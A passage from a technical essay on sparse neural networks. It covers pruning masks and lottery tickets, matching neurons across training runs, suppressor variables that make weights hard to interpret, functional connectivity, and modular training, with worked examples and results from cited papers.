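| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

The random tickets were never more than half a point behind the best method, except with VGG-19 at 98% sparsity on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, the random ticket reached 55.9% accuracy and GraSP reached 57.1%. At the same sparsity and on the same dataset, ResNet-32 reached 43.9% with a random ticket, 39.4% with GraSP and 32.1% with SNIP.

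Su and colleagues also chose masks using corrupted data, with random labels and each image's pixels scrambled, and then trained the pruned networks on the real images. These networks were as accurate as those whose masks came from real data, so the positions of the connections kept by such masks cannot be evidence about the images.

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a newer method that finds masks at or near the start of training. These masks consistently beat their shuffled versions with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, especially when few weights remain. So good positions may exist at that stage, and the early pruning methods of 2020 may have failed the shuffling test because they chose positions badly.

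All these networks are convolutional, so their connections are weights in small filters and none of these results concerns the choice of pixels. The closest evidence is Tomczak's MNIST experiment, in which it mattered which pixels the mask covered but hardly mattered how the connections were divided among neurons. There is also a hint in Redman and colleagues' account of Pellegrini and Biroli's fully connected network, where SNIP and SynFlow gave less local receptive fields than iterative pruning.

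### Why masks from trained networks behave differently

The positions of the remaining weights start to matter once training has put information into the weights. When Frankle and colleagues pruned the smallest weights after training, shuffling the mask reduced accuracy. They pruned in one step, but they cite *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* for the same effect. They also applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning at different points in training. Networks pruned later were more accurate and lost more accuracy from shuffling.

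This seems to conflict with the lottery tickets of Su and colleagues, whose masks also came from trained networks. The difference is that Su and colleagues reset the pruned network's weights to their values before training, whereas iterative pruning of larger networks usually resets them to values from early in training.

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* by iteratively pruning a ResNet-20 to 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10. They trained the resulting mask with weights from its own network and with weights from a network that had a different random initialization. With weights from before training, accuracy was 87.8% for the mask's own network and 86.9% for the other one. With weights from epoch 25 of 200, it was 90.4% and 87.0%. Early training therefore improved accuracy when the mask was used with its own network's weights, but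 made almost no difference with the other network's.

A likely explanation is that a trained network has reached one of many possible solutions, and the mask marks the weights that are large in that solution. After a few epochs, the network is already moving toward that solution, so the mask keeps the weights the network will need. A network retrained from scratch can reach a different solution.

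Adnan and colleagues have evidence that, at 90% sparsity, the mask and the early weights together lead a network back to nearly the same solution, while a fresh run finds a different one that is about as accurate (91.1% in both cases). Five networks trained with the same mask and early weights, but with the data in a different order, disagreed on 3.5% of the test images, compared with 9.3% for five networks pruned independently.

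### Matching neurons before comparing masks

As noted earlier, hidden neurons have no fixed identity across runs, so we have to match them before comparing masks. Suppose that network A has four input pixels, two hidden neurons with rectifiers and one output:

$$h_1 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(x_3 - x_4), \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2$$

Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order:

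$$h_1 = \sigma(x_3 - x_4), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + 2h_2$$

For the image (1, 1, 1, 0), A computes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 and B computes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The two networks give the same output for every image, but their first-layer masks are

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&1\\1&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All eight entries differ, so someone comparing the tables directly would conclude that the second run had found completely different connections. Swapping the rows of one mask removes every difference. In a deeper network, the swap also reorders the columns of the next layer's mask, because that layer takes these neurons as inputs. If $P_l$ is the table that reorders the neurons of layer $l$, the reordered mask is

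$$M_l' = P_l\, M_l\, P_{l-1}^{\top}$$

For the first layer, $P_0$ leaves everything in place because each pixel has a fixed identity. The outputs also stay in place because each one stands for a class. The problem therefore does not arise in Billaudelle and colleagues' network on the BrainScaleS-2 chip, where each receiving neuron stood for a species of flower.

Liu, Van der Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Insights into Sparse Neural Networks*, turned the matching into a measure of distance. If $G_i$ is the set of inputs of neuron $i$, the distance between two neurons is the number of inputs that only one of them has, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

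$$d(i,j) = \frac{|G_i \setminus G_j| + |G_j \setminus G_i|}{|G_i \cup G_j|}$$

The distance is 0 when two neurons have identical inputs and 1 when they share none. Suppose a third network, C, has one neuron connected to pixels 3 and 4 and another connected to pixels 1 and 3. The distances between its neurons and those of A are as follows.

| | C, first neuron (3, 4) | C, second neuron (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
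| A, first neuron (1, 2) | 1 | 0.67 |
| A, second neuron (3, 4) | 0 | 0.67 |

Pairing the neurons in their given order gives distances of 1 and 0.67, an average of 0.83. Pairing them crosswise gives 0.67 and 0, an average of 0.33, so the distance between the masks is 0.33. With 784 neurons there are far too many pairings to try, so Liu and colleagues use the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm that finds the pairing with the smallest average distance without trying them all. They then reorder the neurons and move on to the next layer.

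The algorithm picks the pairing that makes the masks most alike, so even unrelated masks have a distance below 1. If each network has 784 neurons with five random inputs out of 784, a neuron in one network shares at least one input with about 25 neurons in the other. Two neurons that share one of their five inputs have a distance of 0.89, so a distance near 0.89 means the masks have no real similarity.

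### Many wirings, similar accuracy

The shuffling results above come from pruning. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence for networks that rewire while they learn, because they trained theirs with SET. They began with ten sparse multilayer perceptrons that had nearly identical masks, each with 0.6% of the possible connections, or about five per neuron. Each mask differed from the previous one in 1% of its connections, and no two were more than about 0.2 apart. Over 200 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, the distances between masks grew to about 0.6, while test accuracy stayed between 87.3% and 88.0%.

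Two neurons with the same fan-in and a distance of 0.6 share 57% of their inputs. The final masks were therefore much less alike than the starting masks, but still more alike than unrelated masks. It is unclear how much of the remaining similarity came from the shared start and how much from the images.

Liu and colleagues also trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 from unrelated random masks, with 0.7% of the connections. The masks stayed far apart, though training should have drawn them together if the data favoured one best mask. The networks' accuracies were all between 64.9% and 65.6%. Each mask also moved far from its starting point. In the one network they tracked, the distance between the starting and final masks was about 0.8, which corresponds to sharing a third of the inputs.

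The distance counts all connections equally, although the deletion experiments of Sulyok and colleagues showed that many of them have little effect. Two SET masks could therefore share most of the connections that matter and still be far apart.

Some sets of connections work better than others, even though many are equally good. Liu and colleagues saved the masks of ten networks every 100 epochs during SET training, then gave each mask new random weights and trained it again. SET's starting mask is random and has the same number of connections per layer as the later masks, so it can serve as a shuffled mask for comparison. Masks saved later reached higher accuracy after retraining, which means that rewiring had found better connections than random ones. These networks had only 0.5% of the possible connections and learned CIFAR-10, a hard task for a fully connected network. On Fashion-MNIST,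 however, fixed random masks were only slightly less accurate than SET's.

The mask alone did not account for all of SET's performance, though. When the mask was taken after about epoch 400, networks with new random weights no longer matched the original SET network, and networks that kept the learned weights did much better than those with new ones.

### Moving a pruning mask to a new start

Adnan and colleagues used matching to find out why a pruning mask from network A works so badly with the weights of network B. They hypothesized that the mask is fine but its rows and columns are in the wrong order for B. A connection that was important to the fifth filter of A is assigned to the fifth filter of B, which may do something different.

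They trained two dense networks, A and B, from different random starts and pruned A iteratively. They then matched each layer's neurons by how similar their outputs were on the training images, and reordered A's mask to fit B. Finally, they reset B to its weights from an early epoch and trained it with the reordered mask. This matching does not use the masks, so unlike Liu and colleagues' distance, it cannot make the masks look more alike than they are. The figures below are test accuracies (%) at 95% sparsity, with weights reset to epoch 25.

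| Network and data | A's mask, A's weights | A's mask, B's weights | Reordered mask, B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.4 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| The same, 16 times as wide | 96.1 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 54.7 | 57.6 |
| The same, 16 times as wide | 81.6 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.1 | 60.8 | 62.8 |

Reordering helped in every case. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 42% of the lost accuracy in the narrow network and 66% in the wide one, but on ImageNet it recovered only 27%. Adnan and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to their matching algorithm, which finds only an approximate match and, on ImageNet, used a small part of the training images. The algorithm matches wide networks more closely, which is consistent with their better results. They also cite a 2024 study by Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, in which certain networks could reuse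 a reordered mask without any loss.

Some of the loss may be real, however, because B may have filters with no counterpart in A, in which case no reordering could make the mask fit. The experiment also tests only whether the reordered mask works for B, which is a weaker requirement than matching the mask that pruning B would have produced.

### Connections, fields and totals

Whether training finds the same wiring again depends on what we compare, and individual connections are the least stable. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) describes a five-layer network trained several times from the same starting weights, with only the order of the data changed. Magnitude pruning removed some weights in certain runs and kept them in others, and the same happened in ResNet-20. Because the runs share their starting weights, neurons can be compared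 directly without matching them first. The paper suggests that there may be no single best sparse architecture. We therefore shouldn't draw conclusions from the presence or absence of a particular connection in one trained network.

The receptive fields of matched neurons are partly reproducible, if the reordering results carry over from filters to fully connected layers. There is better evidence that the general character of the fields is reproducible. Redman and colleagues trained and pruned three separate networks for each kind of image and found narrower fields on photographs than on the Gaussian clone. They compared widths over whole layers without matching neurons, so their result does not show that a particular field reappears in another run. In the model of Lufkin and colleagues, the random initialization determined where a field formed. One run can therefore show that fields are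 local and roughly how wide they are, but a field's position may differ in the next run.

The total number of connections per input should be the most stable, because chance differences between individual connections largely cancel out in the total. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons connects to pixel P with a probability of 10% and to pixel Q with a probability of 5%, independently in each run. A neuron connected to P in one run has only a 10% chance of being connected to P in the next. But P would have about 100 connections in every run, give or take 9, and Q about 50, give or take 7. P would almost always have more connections than Q, even though few of the individual connections recur.

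Real neurons do not choose independently, so this calculation shows only why totals can be stable. The experimental support is also indirect. The reshuffling results of Grooten and colleagues are averages over groups of inputs. They show that a network reliably distinguishes signals from noise, but they are weaker evidence of how it ranks one signal against another, especially if the two are redundant.

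A large difference between groups of inputs is credible from a single run, but a small difference between two inputs needs to be confirmed with more runs. One check is to train several times and count how many top-ranked inputs each pair of runs shares. Two random choices of 50 of MNIST's 784 pixels would share about three on average. They would share more if both avoided the black border, so it is fairer to compare the runs with random choices from the pixels that vary.

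## Does a connection show what the neuron uses the input for?

If a network gives an input many connections in every training run, it probably relies on that input, but the connections alone don't show what it uses the input for. The input may carry information about the answer, or it may only cancel noise from another input. Two neurons with the same inputs can also use them differently, and in a very sparse network some connections cannot affect the output at all.

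### Inputs that cancel noise

Suppose a neuron has to recover a signal $s$ from two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $d$ is a disturbance unrelated to the signal. Both $s$ and $d$ have mean zero and variance one. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses this example for brain recordings, where $d$ might be a heartbeat that both sensors pick up.

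The best weights are 1 and −1, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Input 2 is a suppressor variable. It doesn't help predict $s$ by itself, but it gets a weight of the same magnitude as the input that contains the signal. If all we know is that both weights are nonzero, we can infer only that at least one of the two inputs contains the signal.

Rewiring rules should keep the connection to input 2 because it reduces the neuron's error. With input 1 alone, the best weight is 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.5. Adding input 2 brings the error to zero. RigL would add input 2 only after input 1. For a neuron connected to neither, the average gradient on input 2 is zero, because $d$ is unrelated to $s$. Once the neuron has a weight of 0.5 on input 1, its remaining error is $0.5s - 0.5d$, which contains the disturbance, so the gradient on input 2 is no longer zero. The finished mask has a one for both inputs.

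The sign of a weight does not show whether an input is a suppressor. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in the mean of input 1 but not of input 2, and the noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. The best classifier gives both inputs positive weights, with the weight on input 2 twice as large. Input 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and input 2 has 0.04, while the weighted sum reaches 0.92. The weight on input 2 is large partly because that input has a small range. Rescaling both inputs to a variance of one, as most of the input-ranking experiments did, would reduce the weight on input 2 to about 43% of the weight on input 1, which is still far from zero.

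Suppressors also occur in time series. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus can subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. Both periods then get large weights, although the earlier one is only a baseline. A time-series filter that learns its own span could extend to time steps it uses only for comparison.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose the level of a substance in the blood indicates a disease. The normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that the model depends on sex might wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

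### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A backward model computes the signal from the data, and its weights specify how to do so. A forward model describes how the signal appears in the data, and its coefficients form what they call an activation pattern. A neuron is a backward model. For the linear case, they give a formula that converts its weights into the pattern:

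$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

Here $W$ has one column of weights for each output (in the rest of this text, each neuron has a row), $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. With one output, $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is a single number, so the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, which lists the covariance of each input with the output. In the example, input 1 has a variance of 2, input 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1:

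$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern picks out the input that contains the signal and gives the suppressor zero.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) explains that the short form also works for several outputs if they are uncorrelated, but hidden neurons usually are correlated. Suppose two independent inputs with unit variance feed two neurons, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$. The short form gives $h_2$ the pattern (1, 1), while the full formula gives it (0, 1), because when $h_1$ is held fixed, a change in $h_2$ reflects only $x_2$.

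The conversion also needs good weights. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial, limits it to classifiers that take the covariance of the inputs into account, and advises caution when the classifier is inaccurate. A mask can violate the covariance condition. If the neuron in the first example has no connection to input 2, its best weight on input 1 is 0.5, and its output has a covariance of 1 with input 1 and 0.5 with input 2. The pattern then gives input 2, the disturbance, half as much credit as input 1, which contains the signal, although the neuron isn't connected to input 2. So the conversion is safest for a neuron that already has the connections it needs.

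### Explanation methods on data with known suppressors

Explainable AI methods aim to show why a model gave a particular answer, often by scoring the importance of each input. In 2021, Wilming and colleagues tested many of these methods on linear classifiers trained to separate two classes of artificial images. Each image combined a pattern that depended on the class with a disturbance pattern and random noise, so they knew which pixels were related to the class and could check whether each method highlighted only those. Most methods could not tell the informative pixels from suppressors. Sparse weights do not solve this problem, since a model may need a suppressor to reach its best accuracy.

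Two standard tests alter an input and measure how much the error grows. Pixel flipping removes the input, for example by setting its weight to zero. Permutation shuffles the input's values among the examples, which keeps their distribution but breaks their link with the other variables. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the increase in error for both tests when the noise in an informative input and the noise in a suppressor have correlation $c$. Removing the suppressor raises the squared error by $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$, where $\alpha$ is the informative input's weight and $s_1^2$ is the variance of its noise. Shuffling the suppressor raises the error by twice as much. Both tests therefore assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated.

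The table below compares the measures for the neuron with weights 1 and −1. The last row is for a neuron that learns new weights after losing the input.

| Measure | Input 1 (signal and disturbance) | Input 2 (disturbance) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in error, input removed | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in error, input shuffled | 4 | 2 |
| Rise in error, input removed and neuron retrained | 1 | 0.5 |

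The altering tests correctly show that the neuron gets worse without input 2. They mislead only if we take this as evidence that input 2 is related to the signal. In both papers, Wilming and colleagues tentatively propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target by itself. That rule excludes suppressors, but it also excludes some inputs that the answer depends on.

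### Two copies of one input

A missing connection is also hard to interpret. With two identical inputs A and B, as in the earlier example, chance can decide which one a neuron keeps. Suppose the neuron should output their common value, and it starts with weights of 0.3 on A and 0.1 on B. Because the inputs are equal, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference stays at 0.2. Training stops when the weights add up to 1, at 0.6 and 0.4. A rule that drops the smallest weight then removes B, and with further training A's weight grows to 1. If the starting weights had been swapped, the rule would have removed A instead, so the missing connection reflects only the random starting weights.

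Brain imaging has the same problem. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that a voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) may get zero weight when other voxels are enough to decode the stimulus, especially if training penalises nonzero weights. Its simple remedy is to interpret only a model's accuracy, not its weights. For masks, that would mean not interpreting receptive fields at all.

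A less drastic option is to calculate the covariance between the neuron's output and every input, including those it has no connection to. In the example, A and B have the same covariance with the output, which shows that B could substitute for A. However, *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) argues that multiplying by the covariance can blur the place where the classes differ most across all the sensors and time points. If a neuron connects to one pixel whose neighbour has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the resulting pattern is 1 for the pixel and 0.9 for the neighbour. On photographs, patterns will therefore be smoother and wider than masks, partly because of the images rather than the neuron. Patterns are better than weights for finding where else in the image the same information is available, but weights are the better guide to what a neuron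 computes.

### One mask, several functions

Even if every connected input matters, a mask does not specify how the neurons combine them. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons with rectifiers, and one output:

$$h_1 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2 + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(x_1 + x_2 + b_2), \qquad f = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2$$

With different biases and outgoing weights, this network can compute three different functions.

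| Function | $b_1$, $b_2$ | $v_1$, $v_2$ | Output, both inputs 0 | Output, one input 1 | Output, both inputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0, −1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0, −1 | 1, −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three networks have the same mask, with every connection present, and all their first-layer weights are +1, so pictures of those weights would be identical. The OR and exclusive-or networks also have the same biases and differ only in one outgoing weight.

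Exclusive-or also shows the limits of the remedies for suppressors. If both inputs are 0 or 1 at random, neither is related to the answer by itself, though together they determine it. The rule proposed by Wilming and colleagues would exclude both inputs, and the pattern is (0, 0) because each input has zero covariance with the output. An input that is unrelated to the target by itself but whose removal raises the error could therefore be a suppressor or part of a combination that determines the target.

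### Connections that lead nowhere

A connection affects the output only if it lies on a path from an input to an output. *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity* (Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron forward reachable if a path leads to it from an input, and backward reachable if a path leads from it to an output. A connection is functional if it starts at an input or a forward-reachable neuron and ends at an output or a backward-reachable neuron. If a first-layer neuron connects to ten pixels but has no outgoing connections, all ten connections are non-functional, even if they form a clear picture.

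This is common in extremely sparse networks. One of the networks they tested has 1,024 neurons in its first hidden layer and 512 in the next. If a random mask keeps 0.1% of the connections between them, each first-layer neuron has about 0.5 outgoing connections on average, and about 60% of the neurons have none (0.999 to the power of 512 is 0.60). More than half of the receptive fields in such a starting mask could have no effect on the output.

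Rewiring did not fix this when Pasande and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-100 and rewired them much as SET does. At 99.9% sparsity, only 48% of the connections were functional at the end of training when the starting mask followed SET's formula, which gives smaller layers a larger share of their possible connections. Only 19% were functional when every masked layer started equally sparse. The middle layers lost the most. At 99% and 99.5% sparsity, nearly all connections stayed functional with SET's formula, so the problem probably affects few of the masks discussed so far.

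They also tested a version that removes non-functional connections first and places nearly all new ones where they complete a path. With SET's formula, it kept more than 98% of connections functional, and accuracy at 99.9% sparsity rose from 8.2% to 14.7%, so the non-functional connections had been wasted. Checking for them takes one pass through the mask from the input and another from the output, so anyone plotting receptive fields from a very sparse network can leave them out. A functional connection can still be useless, for instance if its weight is tiny or if it feeds a neuron whose bias is so negative that the neuron never switches on.

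### Edge-like fields that measure curvature

A neuron's projective field is the set of later neurons that receive its output, together with the weights of those connections. If each neuron's incoming weights are a row of one layer's weight matrix, its projective field is a column of the next layer's matrix. The stroke detector described earlier has an output of 1.5 for a thin vertical stroke. In one network, its outgoing weight to the output for the digit 1 is +2, so it raises the score of that digit by 3. In another, its outgoing weight to the output for 0 is −2, so it lowers the score of 0 by 3. The neuron has the same receptive field in both networks, but its output is evidence for a digit in the first and against a digit in the second.

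Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) showed in *Network model of shape-from-shading* that a receptive field alone can be misleading about what a neuron does. They trained a network to determine the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Its hidden units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of neurons in the visual cortex that researchers commonly consider edge or bar detectors.

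*Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), an earlier account, describes the network in detail. It had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units, and learned from 2,000 images of curved surfaces that differed in position, curvature and lighting. The images contained no sharp boundaries, so the hidden units could not have learned to detect the outlines of objects. After about 40,000 training steps, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

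In Sejnowski and Lehky's network, most hidden units had oriented receptive fields like those of simple cells. Their outgoing weights divided them into groups that were not obvious from their incoming weights. In some units, the outgoing weights depended on the direction in which the surface curved most. In others, they depended on the size or sign of the curvature, so these units helped to tell convex surfaces from concave ones. A few units had round fields and distinguished the larger from the smaller of the surface's two main curvatures. Sejnowski and Lehky write that a hidden unit's function became clear only when they examined its outputs. The same kinds of unit appeared in many training runs with different random starts, though the details of the fields varied.

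Sejnowski and Lehky present curvature measurement as an alternative to edge detection, and suggest testing it by showing curved surfaces to real cells. Their result does not show that cells in the cortex measure curvature. The network was also dense, and its input units already compared each point of the image with its surroundings. But the result is enough to refute the argument that a receptive field identifies a neuron's purpose, because it shows that a unit with an edge-like field can be useful for a task in which there are no edges to find.

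Projective fields are not always enough either. Some hidden units had irregular fields, and Sejnowski and Lehky thought combinations of units might carry information that single units do not show. They could interpret the outgoing weights only because they had chosen what each output unit represented.

### Testing a reading by changing the inputs

Most of these objections apply only to the mask, not to the weights. A picture of a first-layer neuron's weights shows exactly how the neuron weights each input, and anyone who also has the bias can calculate its response to any image. The picture may not show what the response is for, but it allows definite predictions, which can be tested by altering the inputs.

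The ten-pixel stroke detector is a simple case. It has positive weights in column 14 and negative weights in column 16, so it should respond to a thin stroke in column 14 and ignore a broad one that covers both columns.

| Image | Pixels blacked out | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin stroke | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Thin stroke | column 14 | −1 | 0 |
| Thin stroke | column 16 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Broad stroke | none | −1 | 0 |
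| Broad stroke | column 16 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Blacking out column 16 has no effect on the thin stroke, because those pixels are already black. Someone who tested only thin strokes would conclude that the column is irrelevant. On the broad stroke, the same change switches the neuron on, which shows that the column keeps the neuron off for broad strokes. A test therefore needs images in which the altered inputs are active.

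The prediction for such a test on a trained network should be written down before anyone sees the results, because almost any change in accuracy can be explained afterwards. The test also requires choosing a replacement value for the input. In raw MNIST images, zero means black, which is a normal value for a pixel. After rescaling to a mean of zero, it means average brightness, which may be rare in the data. Shuffling a pixel's values among the images ensures that each replacement is a value the pixel takes in the data, but it can pair values that never occur together.

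The neuron's output shows what it responds to, and the network's accuracy shows whether that response matters. Accuracy is more informative when measured separately for each class, since a neuron that helps with only one digit out of ten may barely change the average. The test also needs a control. If blacking out ten other central pixels of similar variance reduces accuracy just as much, the ten that the neuron connects to are not special. Testing without retraining shows whether this particular network depends on the input, while retraining after the change shows whether the task requires it.

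Altering one input at a time cannot show how the inputs work together. For two inputs that are 0 or 1, we can compare the effect of the second input when the first is on with its effect when the first is off:

$$I = \big(f(1,1) - f(1,0)\big) - \big(f(0,1) - f(0,0)\big)$$

The interaction between two inputs is zero for any weighted sum, including one with a suppressor. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for exclusive-or. A suppressor and one input of an exclusive-or are both unrelated to the answer by themselves, but only the exclusive-or input has an interaction, so testing for both properties can tell them apart.

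Sparse connections make this kind of test much easier, even when a picture of the mask shows nothing recognizable. A neuron with ten inputs has 45 pairs to check, and if each input is either on or off, there are only 1,024 combinations, so a computer can try them all. A neuron with 784 inputs has about 307,000 pairs and far too many combinations to try. In the SparseLUT networks mentioned earlier, a lookup table already lists each neuron's response to every possible combination of input values.

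### What remains open in deeper layers

Only the first layer receives pixels directly. Suppose every neuron has ten inputs, chosen at random from the layer before. A neuron in the second layer then depends on about 94 of MNIST's 784 pixels, and one in the third layer depends on about 570. A picture of those 570 pixels is almost useless because they cover most of the image. The strength of each pixel's influence also varies from image to image, because the rectifiers in between switch on and off. We can calculate the exact influence for one image, but no single picture holds for all of them.

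Tests that remove hidden neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that matter. If we read any output above 0.4 as "yes", the AND network in the table above still gives every correct answer after we remove either hidden neuron, because the output when both inputs are 1 falls only from 1 to 0.5. A tester would conclude that neither neuron matters, but removing both makes every answer "no".

Altering a hidden neuron can also create a state that the network never reaches by itself. In the exclusive-or network, $h_2$ is above zero only when both inputs are 1, and then $h_1$ is 2. Setting $h_2$ to 1 while $h_1$ is 0 gives an output of −2, which no real input can produce. This output follows from the outgoing weights, but it reveals little about how the network handles real inputs.

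The hardest gap to close is knowing what the neurons in the next layer mean. In the curvature network, the outgoing weights led directly to units whose meaning Sejnowski and Lehky had fixed in advance. In a network with more layers, they lead to other hidden neurons with no assigned meaning. Explaining what a neuron does for those neurons requires knowing what they do for the layer after that, and so on to the output. Altering inputs can confirm that a neuron responds to thin vertical strokes and that the network's accuracy depends on it, without showing why the later layers need that response.

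## Does the method carry over to language models and data without a spatial layout?

To read an MNIST mask, a viewer must know each pixel's place on the grid, which the network does not provide. If someone has shuffled the pixels, a viewer who knows the shuffle can undo it. Many other kinds of data, such as the molecules and malware that Ravichandran and colleagues used, have no grid, so a neuron's connections form a list in arbitrary order.

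One could still draw a map by placing correlated inputs near each other. For photographs, this would roughly recover the pixel grid, because neighbouring pixels tend to be the most correlated. For molecular features, a compact patch on the map would show only that the neuron's inputs are correlated, not what they have in common.

Language models are even harder to interpret this way. They predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so people can read their inputs and outputs, but their layers exchange thousands of numbers that have no spatial positions or labels. A mask might show that neuron 812 takes input from channels 37 and 1,204, but this explains nothing until someone works out what those channels represent.

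### A mask that nobody read

When inputs have names but no spatial layout, a table can show their connections in place of a picture. The data in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) suited such a table, but the paper used the mask only to speed up learning.

The study concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Leon tested whether seven mechanisms borrowed from biology, one of them a mask, shorten the delay. In the first task, sparse parity, each example is a list of 40 numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the product of the first three, and the other 37 are noise. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Every ten epochs, the program kept the 35% of that layer's weights with the largest magnitudes and masked the rest, leaving 14,000 of 40,000 connections. Masked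 weights stayed in memory and could return at a later update.

The mask worked best when combined with homeostasis, a rule that raises a neuron's threshold when the neuron is active too often and lowers it when it is active too rarely. The table gives the average epoch, over up to 20 runs, at which networks first classified all the test examples correctly.

| Mechanisms switched on | Epoch of perfect test accuracy |
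|---|---|
| None | 137 |
| Homeostasis only | 69 |
| Mask only | 43 |
| Mask and homeostasis | 22 |
| All seven | 18 |

The second task had 40,000 inputs, only 200 training examples and some wrong labels. Without homeostasis, none of the twelve configurations did well on new examples when all connections were present, but all of them reached 90% accuracy with the mask. With homeostasis, the mask delayed perfect accuracy in 16 of 17 comparisons, so sparse wiring does not always speed up learning.

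Leon reports how many connections the mask kept and many statistics of the neurons' activity, but not which inputs kept their connections. On sparse parity this would be easy to check, because only the first three inputs matter. But even the noise inputs must have at least about 300 connections each, because the useful inputs cannot take up all the connections, as in the robot experiments. In networks with the mask and homeostasis, about seven neurons were enough to reproduce the whole network's decisions, so a table of connections for those seven would be more informative than a count over all 1,000 neurons, which would mostly describe neurons that hardly matter.

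### Giving neurons a place

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, supplied the missing layout themselves. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, gives every neuron a position on a plane and penalises long connections, much as long nerve fibres cost a brain energy and space. If one neuron sits a fraction $x$ of the way along its layer and another sits a fraction $x'$ of the way along the next, the connection between them has length

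$$d = A\,|x - x'| + y_*$$

where $A$ sets the cost of sideways distance and $y_*$ is the gap between layers. Training minimises the error plus $\lambda \sum d\,|w|$, with a similar term for the biases. In the experiments with formulas, $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1. A weight of 0.5 between neurons at the same place along their layers then adds 0.05 to the sum, while the same weight between opposite ends adds 1.05.

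Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections because it changes weights but cannot move neurons. So every 200 steps, the program takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with the neuron in its layer that reduces the connection cost most, if any swap does. The neurons keep their weights when they move, so the network computes the same function as before. Inputs and outputs can usually be swapped too. The method never deletes a connection, but most are too thin to see in its diagrams, where the thickness of each line is proportional to the size of the weight.

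The number of modules in these diagrams and the variables each one uses can reflect structure in the data, but the modules' compactness is not a finding about the data because the penalty favours short connections. One network learned two formulas at once, $y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$. Its diagram split into two parts, one connected to $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other to $x_1$ and $x_3$. Another network learned $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2}$, and the only active neuron in its third hidden layer closely tracked the sum under the square root.

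The arithmetic tasks were less predictable. A network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59 developed three parallel modules. In two of them, the network's internal codes for the 59 numbers formed a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. These large drops suggest that each module supplies something the others lack. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but two reliable voters can usually still give the right answer without a third.

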